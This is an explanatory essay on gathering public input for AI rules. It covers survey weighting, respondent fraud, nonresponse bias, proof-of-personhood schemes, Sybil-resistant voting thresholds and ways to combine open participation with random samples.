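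Suppose half of a country's adults have a degree. If 30% of graduates and 50% of everyone else support the dosage rule, overall support is 40%. A panel supplies 1,000 people, but 800 of them are graduates, so the raw result is 34%.

Weighting corrects this. Each person's weight is their group's share of the population divided by its share of the sample, which is 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for graduates and 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for everyone else. The two groups then count equally, and the result is the correct 40%.

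Real surveys have to match the population on several traits at once. A common method, called raking, adjusts the weights to match one trait, then the next, and repeats the cycle until all of them match.

The correction makes the result less precise, because half of it now depends on 200 people. Statisticians express the loss as an effective sample size, the number of equally weighted people who would give the same precision:

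effective size = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights) = 1,000² / (800 × 0.625² + 200 × 2.5²) = 640.

The margin of error grows from 3.1 to 3.9 percentage points, which is usually worth accepting to remove an error of 6 points. Correcting the surplus of Americans in OpenAI's 2025 survey in the same way would have reduced its 1,000 participants to an effective sample size of about 720.

Weighting is riskier when some panelists lie about who they are. For example, 50 of the 200 people who say they have no degree might be lying, perhaps because the panel company is short of non-graduates and sends more surveys to anyone who claims to be one.

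| Group | People in the sample | Weight | Weighted count | Share of the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduates | 800 | 0.625 | 500 | 50% |
| Genuine non-graduates | 150 | 2.5 | 375 | 37.5% |
| Impostors | 50 | 2.5 | 125 | 12.5% |

The impostors are 5% of the sample but carry 12.5% of the weight. If they all support the dosage rule, they raise its weighted support from 40% to just over 46%. If 81 of the 200 were impostors, the rule would have a weighted majority. Without weights, it would not have a majority even if all 200 were impostors.

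Some pollsters, including YouGov, cap the largest weights. A cap of 2 in this example would cut the impostors' share to 10% and raise the effective sample size to 800. But it would also undo part of the correction that the weights provide. Non-graduates would count for only 40% of the result instead of half, so without any impostors the survey would report 38% support rather than 40%.

Quotas don't avoid the problem. If the company keeps recruiting until it has 500 people who say they have no degree, and a quarter of them are lying, 125 of the 1,000 respondents will be impostors, which is 12.5% again.

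In Britain, a 2024 YouGov survey for the Bible Society, a Christian charity, found that 12% of people attended church at least once a month, up from 8% in 2018, with a marked rise among the young. The British Social Attitudes survey, which uses random sampling, found no such rise. Pew Research Center reports that in that survey, the share of 18- to 34-year-olds who were Christian churchgoers fell from 8% to 6% over the same period. *No revival in sight*, by NatCen, the research institute that runs the survey, also finds no revival in the whole population.

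YouGov had rechecked its data when the result first attracted attention and found nothing wrong with the method. In 2026 it checked again with newer tools and found enough fraudulent respondents to change the main figure by "a few points". It had not applied some of its anti-fraud measures properly in 2024. The survey was also unusually vulnerable because it had separate quotas for combinations of age and ethnicity. YouGov says that fraudsters target hard-to-recruit groups because they expect more surveys and rewards, and that these groups have fewer genuine members to outnumber them.

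The Bible Society withdrew its report in March 2026, almost a year after publishing it. It had repeatedly asked YouGov whether the method was sound and was told that it was, according to Research Live's *YouGov church attendance report withdrawn due to fraudulent responses*. An AI company that buys a sample from a panel would similarly rely on the panel company's assurances. YouGov says that under 1% of its British members now fail its fraud tests.

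### When 52,000 answers are worth 200

Fraud aside, the people who answer a survey may simply differ from those who don't. The statistician Xiao-Li Meng showed in 2018 that the resulting error depends on three quantities:

error = *ρ* × √((*N* − *n*)/*n*) × *σ*

Here *N* is the size of the population and *n* is the number of respondents. The standard deviation *σ* measures how much opinion varies, and equals 0.5 when people are evenly split between yes and no. *ρ* is the correlation, across the whole population, between whether a person responded and what that person thinks.

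The formula is an identity, so it holds exactly for any unweighted sample, random or not. If a fraction *f* of people respond, the covariance between responding and opinion equals *f* times the error, because only respondents contribute to it. Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations, √(*f*(1 − *f*)) and *σ*, gives *ρ*, and rearranging gives the formula.

Suppose 52,000 people out of 260 million answer a question on which the country is evenly split, and *ρ* is only 0.001. The square root is then about 70.7, and the error is

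0.001 × 70.7 × 0.5 ≈ 0.035,

or 3.5 percentage points. A random sample of just 200 people, all of whom answered, would typically miss by the same amount.

Because only one person in 5,000 took part, even a correlation of 0.001 means that supporters were about 15% more likely to respond than opponents. About 21 of every 100,000 supporters answered, compared with 19 of every 100,000 opponents. A gap of that size is plausible for a survey that people choose to join.

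Doubling the sample by recruiting in the same way would not reduce the error, just as it would not with volunteers who follow an open link. The correlation would rise, and the error would stay at 3.5 points.

Weighting removes error from traits the pollster measures, such as education, but probably not error from liking technology. The formula also applies to random samples in which most people decline to take part, including Taiwan's assembly, so *ρ* may not be zero there either.

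Nobody can calculate *ρ* from the survey alone, because that requires knowing what the people who did not respond think. The 0.001 is therefore an illustration, not an estimate for any real panel.

### Anthropic's users and Anthropic's panel

In December 2025, Anthropic invited everyone with a Claude.ai account to be interviewed by a version of its Claude model about what they wanted from AI and what worried them. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports that 80,508 people from 159 countries took part within a week, in 70 languages. At about the same time, YouGov surveyed 51,993 Americans for Anthropic as part of a project called Public Record.

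For the interviews, Anthropic had a complete list of its account holders and invited all of them. But people chose whether to take part, and the list contained only those who had signed up for Claude. Anthropic acknowledges that participants were active users who had already found AI worth using, and that the interviewer asked about their hopes before their concerns. It used Claude to classify the interviews and found that 67% of participants viewed AI positively.

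Only 22% of the people interviewed raised concerns about jobs or the economy, whereas 64% of YouGov's respondents worried about job losses. The gap may reflect differences between users and the public, but it may also reflect the questions. The interviewer let people name their own concerns, while YouGov asked respondents about each of 20 possible harms.

The panel survey gives a fairer indication of how asking only users would change the results, because users and non-users answered the same questions. Job losses were feared by 54% of people who used AI daily at work, 70% of non-users and 64% of the public, so an organiser who consulted only the daily users would have understated the public's fear by 10 points. The survey also found that 46% of daily users at work worried that AI would leave people unable to think for themselves, compared with 62% of those who never used it there.

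Weighting could not have made the interviews representative of non-users. A pollster can count a few non-users many times over, but the interviews presumably included almost none. The interviews are better suited to finding out what kinds of hopes and fears users have, including ones a survey writer would not have thought to list.

Anthropic calls the YouGov survey nationally representative and gives it a margin of error of ±0.6 percentage points. A simple random sample of the same size would have a margin of ±0.43, so the published figure, which corresponds to an effective sample of about 27,000, seems to include the precision lost through weighting. That loss is plausible because YouGov aimed for roughly 1,000 people in most states regardless of population, then had to weight the states back to their true proportions. The effect is clearest in Wyoming, where at least 232 people answered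 but the margin is ±9.1 points, about what a random sample of 116 would give.

The ±0.6 does not account for differences between panel members and other people that the weights do not correct. YouGov weighted the results by state, age, gender, education and race or ethnicity, but not by enthusiasm for technology or willingness to answer surveys. It surveyed only internet users, then weighted them to match all US residents aged 16 and over. The results therefore use online people to represent offline people of the same age and education, who may well feel differently about AI.

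The margin holds only if these differences are tiny. For the result on an evenly split question to be within 0.6 points of the true figure, people on one side could be at most about 2.4% more likely to respond than people on the other, after weighting. Fraud could also cause an error larger than the margin, since if 2% of respondents were bogus and always said yes, they would add one point to the yes share on an evenly split question.

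The survey's main findings would hold even if the errors were much larger than this. For example, 71% of respondents wanted the government involved in AI. If the public were evenly split, people in favour would have to be almost two and a half times as likely to respond as people against, which is hard to believe of a weighted sample. Smaller differences are less reliable. Only 19% of respondents trusted state and local government to make decisions about AI, and 20% trusted the federal government, but this gap is too small to show that the public trusts the federal government more.

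An organiser who needs more certainty could ask a small random sample a few of the same questions. With 1,000 random respondents and a panel whose effective size is 640, a gap of more than about 5 percentage points between the two results would be unlikely to arise by chance. A comparison of this kind, with the British Social Attitudes survey, cast doubt on the churchgoing figures before YouGov found the fraud.

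## Can participants prove they are one person each, and what if some fakes remain?

A panel company checks identities for the organiser, but an organiser who wants to let anyone take part has to ask participants for proof. Proof of personhood shows that an account belongs to a real person who has no other account, ideally without revealing who that person is. The methods differ in how they detect second accounts, what the organiser learns about participants, and which people they exclude.

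### Government documents and iris scans

Many people already prove who they are online with the help of government records. Kimery (2026), in *US Social Security becomes major test of digital identity at scale*, reports that Social Security has reached 105 million online accounts, with identity checks by Login.gov, a government service, and ID.me, a company. If each account belongs to a different adult, about two in five American adults have one.

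Officials try to limit each person to one identity by comparing applicants with existing records. Ford (2020) objects in *Identity and Personhood in Digital Democracy* that people can forge the underlying documents, that a fraudster may only have to bribe or mislead one official, and that someone with one set of documents could also have a second. These faults matter less in a consultation about a chatbot than in a national election, because nobody is likely to obtain 201 false passports to change one rule about drug doses. Photographs of documents give weaker protection. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) warn in *Personhood credentials* that AI tools can produce a realistic selfie of someone holding a driving licence.

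The bigger drawback of checking documents is the loss of privacy. An organiser who checks them usually learns names and dates of birth, and some people will not say under their own name what they want a chatbot to tell users about sex or drugs. Others have no documents. Adler and colleagues cite an estimate that 850 million people, about a tenth of the world's population, lack official identification. No organiser of the AI exercises described so far reports asking every participant for a document. Anthropic's survey came closest because it was run through YouGov, which asks some of its panel members for one.

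World, formerly Worldcoin, uses iris scans instead of identity documents. A device called the Orb photographs a person's irises, software turns the picture into a code, and anyone whose code matches an earlier one cannot enrol again. An organiser who accepted the resulting World ID would receive cryptographic proof that the person had enrolled, but not their name or iris code.

*Compressed to 0* (Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman) puts World's enrolment at more than three million people in late 2023, or about one person in 2,700 worldwide. *World Foundation raises $52 million in token sale to scale proof-of-human infrastructure* (Dina, 2026) reports that money from the sale will help extend World ID to Zoom, Tinder and Docusign. In October 2026, World launched tools for banks and for verifying AI agents, according to *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* (Singal, 2026).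 A consultation that accepted World ID would therefore have to decide whether a verified person may send an agent to vote.

Adler and colleagues report that by August 2024 some governments had restricted Worldcoin's data collection on the grounds that it broke local law, and that some had later relented. An organiser with participants in 70 countries, as Global Dialogues has, would have to check the rules in each one. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also co-founded World. If OpenAI relied on World ID for a consultation, critics could fairly ask why he had a stake in both the company seeking advice and the list of people who may give it.

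Biometric checks also get harder as the list of people grows. Ford considers a scan that wrongly matches two people once in 100,000 comparisons. In a consultation with 1,000 people, software would make about 500,000 comparisons and flag around five innocent pairs. On a list of a billion people, each newcomer would match about 10,000 strangers. India's national identity scheme, Aadhaar, therefore records two irises and ten fingerprints, and treats somebody as a duplicate only if enough of them match. A fraudster could exploit this by faking most of the prints and keeping one or two real ones for later logins.

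### Vouching and meeting in person

In vouching networks, existing members confirm newcomers. Ohlhaver and colleagues describe one, Proof of Humanity, in which applicants submit a video and a deposit, and at least one member has to vouch for them. Any member then has several days to challenge the application. An organiser who relied on such a network could find out who knows whom and, with Proof of Humanity, see people's faces. People with no contacts on the network, or no money for the deposit, cannot join.

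Douceur showed how attackers can exploit vouching. Ford doubts that vouching could establish that each person has only one account, even among honest people. Your friends can confirm that you exist, but they can't rule out a second account they don't know about. Some software tries to detect fake accounts by finding clusters with few links to everyone else. An attacker can evade it by connecting each fake account to a few different honest users, which is easy on websites where people accept most friend requests.

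Ford prefers regular in-person events, which he calls pseudonym parties. Everyone who wants a vote goes to an enclosed public space before a fixed time. The organisers then close the entrances, and somebody scans one code from each person as they leave one by one. The organisers publish the list of codes, and anyone who was there can check that it doesn't contain more codes than the number of people they saw. Parties in different towns have to close their doors at the same moment so that nobody can attend two. To stop local organisers from inventing attendees, Ford suggests secretly sending randomly chosen members from other towns to watch.

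Nobody at a pseudonym party has to show a document or even a face, since people can come in costume. Organisers of a consultation that accepted the codes would learn only that each participant had attended a party. But prisoners, people who cannot travel and people working at that hour would miss out, and a party held at noon in one country would fall at three in the morning in another. In Ford's informal comparison, only pseudonym parties clearly achieve inclusion, equality, security and privacy together, but Ford is one of the people who proposed them. They would suit a gathering like the Creative Commons summit, where 25 people voted, much better than a worldwide consultation.

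### Credentials that reveal nothing else

Adler and colleagues, who included staff of OpenAI, Microsoft and the Collective Intelligence Project, proposed a general design called a personhood credential. An issuer, such as a tax office, gives each person at most one credential. When the holder joins a consultation, their device proves that they have a valid credential and have not already used it there, without revealing which credential it is. The organiser does not learn the holder's name, and the issuer does not learn that the holder took part, even if the two compare records. Holders must periodically renew their credentials or prove themselves again, which limits theft and resale.

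Adler and colleagues want several issuers, so that no single body controls who counts as a person. But each issuer can prevent duplicates only among its own credentials, so if a consultation accepts five issuers, the pharmacy owner can cast five votes. That is far fewer than 201, but 41 members of the patients' forum with five credentials each could reverse the result, which would take 201 members with one each. Accepting a single issuer avoids this problem but excludes everyone that issuer does not serve.

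Privacy also makes sampling harder. An organiser can't learn a participant's age, region or education from a credential that reveals only personhood. Quotas and weights would still depend on what participants say about themselves, unless they also presented separate credentials for those traits.

Adler and colleagues suggest public input on AI as a use for personhood credentials and refer to alignment assemblies, but report no trial. No AI exercise appears to have used World ID, a vouching network or a pseudonym party either.

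| Method | How it catches a second account | What the organiser learns | Who may be unable to take part | Use in AI input exercises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government identity | Officials compare applicants with existing records | Usually name and date of birth | People without documents | Only for some YouGov panel members |
| World ID | Software compares iris codes | That the participant has enrolled | People who refuse a scan, cannot reach an Orb or live where regulators restrict it | None known |
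| Vouching network | Members vouch for applicants and challenge them | Who knows whom, sometimes faces | People without contacts or a deposit | None known |
| Pseudonym party | Everyone has to attend at the same moment | That the participant attended | People who cannot come at that time | None known |
| Personhood credential | Each issuer gives one per person | That the participant holds a credential and has not used it there before | People whom no accepted issuer serves | Proposed, but no known trial |

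### Idena's hired members

A few people can gain control of a system even if it keeps out bots and duplicates. The best-documented case is Idena, a blockchain network that launched in August 2019 and aimed to give each person one vote and an equal reward.

Every one to three weeks, all members had to log in at the same time and solve six puzzles in two minutes. Each puzzle showed a set of photos in two different orders, only one of which told a sensible story. Ohlhaver and colleagues found that bots did not manage to create fake accounts by solving these puzzles from August 2019 to May 2022, the period they studied, although current AI models could probably solve them. Because everyone took the test at the same time, one person could rarely maintain two accounts, and very rarely three.

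Idena also discouraged people from selling their accounts. It locked a fifth of each member's earnings inside the account, and anyone who still had the secret key could withdraw that money and destroy the account, so buyers had little reason to trust sellers. Operators got around this by paying people to keep taking the test while the operators held their keys.

The first sign was many accounts sending their earnings to the same address at the same moment. In December 2020, a Russian operator told the Idena team about a "human pool" of more than 500 people who took the tests for pay or found others to do so. Some operators had modified Idena's software so that participants never saw their own keys. An account earned roughly $2 to $14 a round for at most half an hour's work. Ohlhaver and colleagues estimated median hourly wages at $2.18 in Russia and $0.72 in Indonesia, so an operator could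 pay participants the local rate and keep the rest.

In March 2021, Idena let members openly delegate their accounts to a pool. This made the pools visible, but also cheaper to run, because an operator no longer needed a separate network node for each account. The network peaked at 15,778 accounts in April 2022. By then, accounts outside any pool were a shrinking minority.

Ohlhaver and colleagues examined all 31 pools that had ever had more than 100 accounts. They found signs in every one that the operator held members' keys, such as different accounts making the same transaction at once or in sequence. Some pools sent money to each other, so the researchers treated them as one enterprise, which left 23. In May 2022, those 23 made up less than 0.6% of the separate entities on the network but controlled at least about 40% of its accounts and 48% of its rewards. The three largest controlled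 about 19% of accounts and 24% of rewards.

The evidence that operators controlled these accounts is stronger than the evidence that they paid people for them. Operators with about 14% of the network's accounts admitted paying. Ohlhaver and colleagues inferred that the others paid too, partly because nobody advertised an honest key-keeping service or complained publicly of being cheated by one. But satisfied customers would not have complained either, so some members may have knowingly handed over their keys to save trouble. Photographs showed children taking part in one Egyptian pool, and it is unclear whether anybody paid them. Nikulin founded Idena, and both he and Berman hold its tokens, but the findings reflect badly on the network.

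Each pool had only one vote however many accounts it contained, so the 23 operators did not control 40% of the votes. Pools with more than 15 accounts had 61% of all accounts but about 2.4% of the votes, while people outside any pool had 27% of accounts and 89% of the votes. This worked because operators had a financial reason to declare their pools, but in a consultation with one vote per account, they would have had a strong reason to hide them. Under that system, if operators who supported the dosage rule had held 40% of accounts, and 40% of everyone else had supported it, the rule would have passed with 64% of the vote.

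### A real person may vote for someone else

Proof of personhood establishes that a person is behind an account, but not who decides how the account votes. The pharmacy owner could offer 201 verified people $14 each, the top of Idena's usual range, and reverse the result for $2,814. A check for duplicates would find nothing because every credential would be genuine.

A credential cannot distinguish these hired voters from members of the patients' forum, who mean what they say, or from an employee who votes as the boss asks. Stricter checks may push attackers from buying accounts to hiring people. Ohlhaver and colleagues mention an alleged price of $30 for a World ID at one point in 2023, and argue that if World stops such trading, paid relationships like Idena's may replace it. Regular re-testing would not prevent this hiring, because Idena's hired members came back for each test.

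Ford proposes making bought votes unreliable. At a pseudonym party, each person would enter a private booth and print one real voting code and several false ones. The consultation would ignore votes cast with the false codes, but only that person would know which code was real, so they could sell a false one and vote as they liked with the real one. This is a good defence against pressure from an employer or a violent partner, because the victim wants to vote differently. It helps less with people who have no opinion about chatbots and are happy to earn $14, because they have no reason to cheat the buyer. The buyer might still hesitate to trust them.

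### Rules that make extra votes useless

If some fakes will always get in, organisers could choose a "false-name-proof" voting rule, which gives nobody a reason to create them, but the known results are discouraging. In *Sybil-Resilient Reality-Aware Social Choice*, Shahaf, Shapiro and Talmon (2019) summarise a theorem by Conitzer and colleagues. It shows that when no option has a special status, the only false-name-proof rule is to adopt an option if everybody votes for it, and otherwise to pick the winner at random.

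Extra accounts are useless under this rule. If everyone else agrees with the pharmacy owner, the owner's choice wins with one account. If anyone disagrees, the result is random whether the owner has one account or 201. But an organiser couldn't use the rule, since a single objector could turn a vote of 999 to 1 into a coin toss. Under less drastic rules, extra accounts can change the result because the outcome depends on how many votes each side gets. If 600 votes beat 400, the losing side could win by adding 201 fake accounts.

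Shahaf and colleagues avoid the theorem by treating the status quo differently from the other options. They also let fakes affect the result, as long as the rule meets two conditions, safety and liveness. Safety means that fakes cannot change the status quo against the will of the genuine voters. Liveness means that genuine voters can still change it if enough of them agree, however the fakes vote. Safety is worth little without liveness, because a rule that never changed anything would be safe.

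### How large a majority is safe?

Suppose everyone votes yes or no on one proposal, and a share *σ* of the accounts is fake. In the worst case for safety, every fake votes yes. The organiser wants the proposal to pass only if more than half of the genuine voters support it. Genuine voters are 1 − *σ* of the total, so half of them are (1 − *σ*)/2. Adding the fakes gives the share of all votes that the proposal has to exceed:

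*σ* + (1 − *σ*)/2 = 1/2 + *σ*/2

The required majority is therefore a simple majority plus half the share of fakes. In the dosage example, the owner controls 201 of 1,201 accounts, or 16.7%, so the statement needs more than 58.4% of the votes, or at least 702. It fails because the owner's accounts and the 400 genuine supporters provide only 601. With the owner's votes, it could pass only if at least 501 of the 1,000 other participants, a genuine majority, supported it.

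For liveness, the worst case is that every fake votes no. The genuine voters then have to supply the whole majority, so the share of them who must agree is (1 + *σ*)/2 divided by 1 − *σ*.

| Share of fakes | Votes needed, as a share of all votes | Genuine voters who must agree if all fakes vote no |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | More than 50% | More than 50% |
| 5% | More than 52.5% | More than 55.3% |
| 10% | More than 55% | More than 61.1% |
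| 20% | More than 60% | More than 75% |
| 30% | More than 65% | More than 92.9% |
| One third | More than 66.7% | Impossible |

The last row follows from the formula because even unanimous genuine voters supply only 1 − *σ* of the votes, which exceeds (1 + *σ*)/2 only if *σ* is below one third. With 1,000 genuine voters and 499 fakes, a proposal needs at least 1,000 votes, so the genuine voters can pass it if they all agree. With 500 fakes it needs 1,001, and they can't. Once fakes cast a third of the votes, they can veto every change, though they still cannot force one. If hired members count as fakes, Idena's 40% was over this limit.

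An organiser can also use the formula to work out how many fakes it would take to create a false majority. If a share *s* of votes supports a proposal, most genuine voters support it unless fakes cast at least 2*s* − 1 of all votes. The policies from the Collective Dialogues project had 75% to 81% support, so at least half of the voters would have had to be fakes, all voting yes, for the policies to lack majority support among genuine voters. For a statement with 52% support, 4% of voters being fake would be enough.

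The guarantee depends on everybody voting. On Polis, where people see only some of the statements, fake accounts can concentrate on one of them. If 1,000 genuine people have joined but only 150 have voted on a statement, 30 fake accounts voting on it are 3% of all accounts but 17% of that statement's votes, and the organiser would have to use the 17% figure.

Estimating *σ* is also difficult. Shahaf and colleagues suggest picking accounts at random, judging whether each is genuine, and adding a margin for error. If an organiser checks 100 accounts and finds five fakes, the true share could plausibly be as high as 11%, which would require a majority of 55.5%. Their example of a check is looking at a voter's Facebook profile, which is less convincing now that software can invent a good one. The organiser also has to decide whether people like Idena's hired members count as fakes. Members of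 the patients' forum do not, so the rule does not limit the forum's influence.

Requiring a larger majority makes proposals easier to block, as it did with Polis's scores. If 600 of 1,000 genuine voters support a proposal, an attacker needs 200 fake opponents to stop it under simple majority rule. Under the adjusted rule, 100 are enough, because they both add to the opposition and raise the required majority.

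Shahaf and colleagues have similar rules for harder choices. When there are several options, a new option has to beat the status quo by the larger majority. When people vote on a number, such as how cautious a chatbot should be on a scale from 0 to 10, the rule discards enough of the most extreme votes that fakes alone cannot move the result away from the status quo.

### What would the status quo be for an AI's rules?

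*Reality-Aware Social Choice* (Shapiro and Talmon, 2019) argues that every vote should include the option of leaving things as they are. Otherwise, whoever sets up the vote has already decided that something must change. The paper repeats an example in which nine people choose between three new proposals. Four prefer C, three prefer A and two prefer B, so C wins. But the other five would all rather have kept the status quo.

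When voters decide on a new hospital or a country's first constitution, the status quo is having none. If they choose the status quo, the drafters can return with a better proposal. This idea is harder to apply to a chatbot, because it will still do something when a user asks about drug doses, even if no rule covers them. The status quo is then whatever the current model does, which can change with the next release.

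The choice of starting point can decide who wins. Suppose the chatbot already tells users the maximum dose, and participants vote on whether it should stop. As before, 600 of the 1,000 genuine participants want it to stop, and the pharmacy owner has 201 accounts. The proposal to stop now needs 702 votes and gets 600, so the chatbot keeps telling users the dose, as the owner wants. The rule still meets the definition of safety because the fakes didn't change what the chatbot does, even though they blocked a change that most genuine participants wanted.

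If a company already has written rules, treating them as the status quo gives extra protection to a text that did not come from a public vote. An organiser could instead start from an empty list, so that participants adopt a rule only if they prefer it to having no such rule. Anthropic's 2023 exercise was closer to this, because participants voted on statements for a new list, not on whether to keep the company's own constitution. But starting from an empty list does not remove the model's existing tendencies.

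A temporary baseline might be fairer. The organiser could publish the current wording and some examples of the model's behaviour before the vote. If a simple majority wanted to change a rule but fell short of the larger majority required, the organiser could ask about that rule again after a year. Fakes could then delay a change, but they would have to pass a second round of checks to keep blocking it.

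### Why quadratic voting rewards split identities

Some organisers want to know how strongly people feel as well as which side they are on. Under quadratic voting, which Inclusive.AI tested, votes equal the square root of the tokens spent, so 100 tokens on one option buy 10 votes. This is supposed to stop a rich or passionate person from dominating.

The discount applies separately to each account, so one person can avoid it by dividing the same 100 tokens among several:

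| Accounts | Tokens in each | Votes from each | Total votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| 4 | 25 | 5 | 20 |
| 25 | 4 | 2 | 50 |
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 100 |

In general, splitting tokens evenly among *k* accounts multiplies the votes by the square root of *k*. With 100 accounts, the discount disappears. If votes equaled tokens, splitting would gain nothing.

If the organiser instead gives every account its own 100 free tokens, ten accounts have 100 votes between them. That is ten times as many as an honest participant has, the same advantage they would have in an ordinary election. But the honest participant would need 10,000 tokens in a single account to match them.

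Charging for identities helps only if the price is very high. Suppose tokens cost $1 each and the pharmacy owner has $3,000 to spend. At $30 an identity, the alleged price of a World ID in 2023, the owner gets the most votes by buying 50 identities and putting 30 tokens in each. This gives about 274 votes, compared with 54 from a single identity. With a fixed budget, splitting tokens across identities stops increasing the owner's votes only when each identity costs at least a third of the budget, which here is $1,000. That price would keep out nearly everyone else.

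## What does open participation offer that a sample cannot, and can the two be combined?

An organiser can avoid worrying about fake accounts by inviting a random sample instead of sharing an open link. This loses some things that only an open process provides. How much they matter depends on what the organiser wants to learn from the public.

### The case for letting anyone in

Defenders of open participation believe that people affected by a decision should be able to speak about it, and no organiser can list all of them in advance. Someone planning a consultation on drug doses would think of patients and pharmacists, but might forget the carers who manage somebody else's tablets. An open link lets those carers include themselves, though many won't hear about the consultation or won't have time for it. Recursive Public was open to everyone, yet about half of its international cohort worked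 in or around AI.

Samples can also miss small groups. Suppose one adult in 1,000 has a condition that makes a wrong dose especially dangerous. In a country with 50 million adults, that is 50,000 people. A random panel of 100 has about a 90% chance of including none of them, and even a random sample of 1,000 will miss them 37% of the time. An organiser who realises that the condition matters can invite extra people who have it and report their answers separately. An open process lets them take part even if the organiser never thought of them, but there is usually no check on who is really a patient, so the pharmacy owner can claim to be one too.

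The same arithmetic applies to rare ideas. If one person in 10,000 would think of a useful rule, a random sample of 1,000 has a 10% chance of including such a person. With 6,000 participants the chance is 45%, and it may be higher in an open process if people with unusual ideas are keener to take part. But samples produce new ideas too, and participants in Anthropic's closed exercise wrote 1,127 statements. Openness therefore matters mainly for ideas that hardly anyone has, which are also the easiest to lose in a long list.

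The last argument for open participation is that people can contest a process they can enter. Someone who thinks an open consultation asks the wrong question can say so in it, but their chance of a seat on a national panel of 100 is one in 500,000. This is a good argument, although moderators can delete the objection. In 2023, the Collective Intelligence Project's moderators deleted a statement that humankind should not dabble in AI at all. An organiser who uses a sample can also publish the data and answer complaints, which lets outsiders contest the result without giving them a vote.

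### The case for a sample

Random selection gives a night-shift worker the same chance of an invitation as a professional lobbyist. In an open consultation both may take part, but the lobbyist is far more likely to do so. Random selection also brings in some people who would never have gone looking for a consultation. The usual objection, that a lottery equalises only the invitations because most people decline, therefore weakens the argument for it but doesn't refute it.

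A sample also keeps out small organised groups, but these are sometimes the people with most at stake, like the Danish teachers who protested on their municipality's Facebook page. A sample would have excluded most of those teachers, just as it excludes the pharmacy owner.

Finally, only a sample can support claims about people who did not volunteer, such as an estimate of the share of the country that favours the dosage rule. Even these claims need caution when few of the people invited agree to take part.

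These arguments apply to different tasks, so they conflict less than they seem to. A company can learn what it has overlooked, or whom a rule would hurt, from anyone who takes part, but it needs a sample to say that the public supports a rule. In the essay collection *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*, Barry, Chwalisz and colleagues similarly treat open participation and discussion in smaller groups as complementary, because the first adds breadth and the second adds depth.

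### Must participation be large and representative?

For its 2023 grant programme, OpenAI asked for processes that could scale, and defined a democratic process as one involving a "broadly representative group of people". Moats and Ganguly (2024) question both requirements in *How Democratic is Open AI's Democratic Inputs Program?*. They read the call and the ten teams' reports, interviewed people from four teams, and exchanged emails with two more.

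OpenAI had accepted that online processes would lose some of the benefits of meeting in person. Moats and Ganguly reject the underlying assumption that organisers must choose between paying close attention to a few people and processing many people's input automatically. Some of their interviewees agreed. Carl Miller of Recursive Public thought a process should move back and forth between the general and the particular. Ron Eglash, who oversaw Ubuntu-AI, wanted local discussions to feed into larger ones. These are designers' hopes rather than findings, but a single round of voting cannot do what they describe.

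Moats and Ganguly argue that small groups stay marginal in a representative exercise because larger blocs outvote them, or because organisers approach them in the wrong language or assume they already know the group's concerns. They would rather work with particular communities, whose chosen representatives have a stake in the result. They illustrate this with a small focus group of teachers in Kolkata. Moats and Ganguly had expected complaints about Western examples in ChatGPT's quiz questions, but one teacher worried instead that if ChatGPT wrote similar quizzes for the whole country, students would learn to predict the questions.

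The teachers came through personal contacts, which is a good way to discover a problem but cannot show how many teachers share the worry. Sampling does not inevitably leave small groups outvoted. Under the Collective Dialogues scoring rule, even a small group had something close to a veto, provided the organisers had listed it. Working through community representatives also creates a new problem, because somebody has to decide who represents the patients, and the pharmacy owner could found a patients' association and apply for that role.

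Many of the teams felt that OpenAI was not very interested in their results, and some suspected it already had a plan, although they also said it had not tried to steer them. Moats and Ganguly quote Marci Harris, a civic technology specialist, who calls such exercises "market research" if nothing about them is binding. They last revised their paper in March 2025, before OpenAI's survey on the Model Spec. That survey was not binding either, so Harris's description remains fairly accurate.

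### Open ideas, sampled votes

One way to combine the two is to let anyone propose rules but let only a random sample vote on them. The pharmacy owner's 201 accounts then add nothing to the tally, and members of the patients' forum can vote only if they are invited. But the owner and the forum can still fill the ballot with their own proposals.

Suppose 1,000 people each submit one proposal, 201 of them from the forum, and the sample has time to vote on 50. People online can back as many proposals as they like, and no proposal from outside the forum has 201 supporters. If the organiser picks the 50 with the most online support, forum members can fill every place by all backing the same 50 of their own proposals. If the organiser draws 50 at random, the forum gets about ten, and merging similar proposals before the draw would reduce that number further. The random draw works only if each person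 is limited to one proposal, so fake accounts still matter.

Sampled participants can reject every proposal from the forum, but they cannot adopt a rule that never reached the ballot. Letting them add their own proposals would help. Outsiders could look for attempts to fill the agenda if the organiser published every submission with its arrival time, the reasons for rejecting or merging it, and the method of choosing the final 50. For example, two hundred similar proposals in one evening would be worth questioning.

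During the "yellow vest" protests, France's Economic, Social and Environmental Council (CESE), an official advisory body, let anyone post proposals on its website and vote on them for three weeks from 15 December 2018. CESE's *Gilets jaunes* (2019) reports 9,058 contributions from 31,044 participants. The council passed the proposals to a drafting commission and a group of citizens chosen by lot.

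The most popular proposal was to repeal the 2013 law that legalised same-sex marriage, according to the Catholic Herald. Some commentators suspected a campaign by La Manif pour tous, a movement for the traditional family. Three days after the launch, CESE's *Consultation en ligne spéciale "Gilets jaunes"* (2018) had listed tax advantages for renewable energy and citizen-initiated referendums among the leading subjects. This change in the leading proposals is consistent with a campaign but does not prove one. A few hundred organised supporters could have made a proposal stand out from most others, because the CESE recorded 260,000 votes in total, or about 29 per contribution.

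None of the 20 recommendations in the council's final opinion (Badré and Gillier, 2019, *Fractures et transitions*) concerns same-sex marriage, so the campaign, if there was one, did not win a recommendation. The 28 citizens chosen by lot wrote their own contribution, which the council printed as an annex with a table matching it to the opinion, so readers can check what the council took from them. The annexes contain no such table for the online proposals, so readers cannot tell whether anybody considered the most popular one and rejected it or ignored it.

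The council's president said in a CESE statement that it had originally planned to draw about 20 citizens from the people who took part online. Under that plan, any group that flooded the website would also have been overrepresented in the lottery. Later accounts describe the 28 citizens as randomly chosen to be representative but do not specify the pool they came from, which is one of the most important things for a convener to publish.

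### Two results, side by side

An organiser can also ask open participants and a sample the same questions, and report the results separately. In the dosage example, the open vote would show just over 50% support after the pharmacy owner's intervention, while a sample of 1,000 would show about 40%. A gap that large is very unlikely to arise by chance.

The organiser can use the gap to decide which statements to investigate, but can't tell from the gap alone what caused it. It might come from fake accounts, from the patients' forum, or from volunteers who know more about drug doses than most people do. The gap can also be useful when nobody has cheated. If carers strongly oppose a rule that the sample mildly supports, the company has learned whom the rule would burden.

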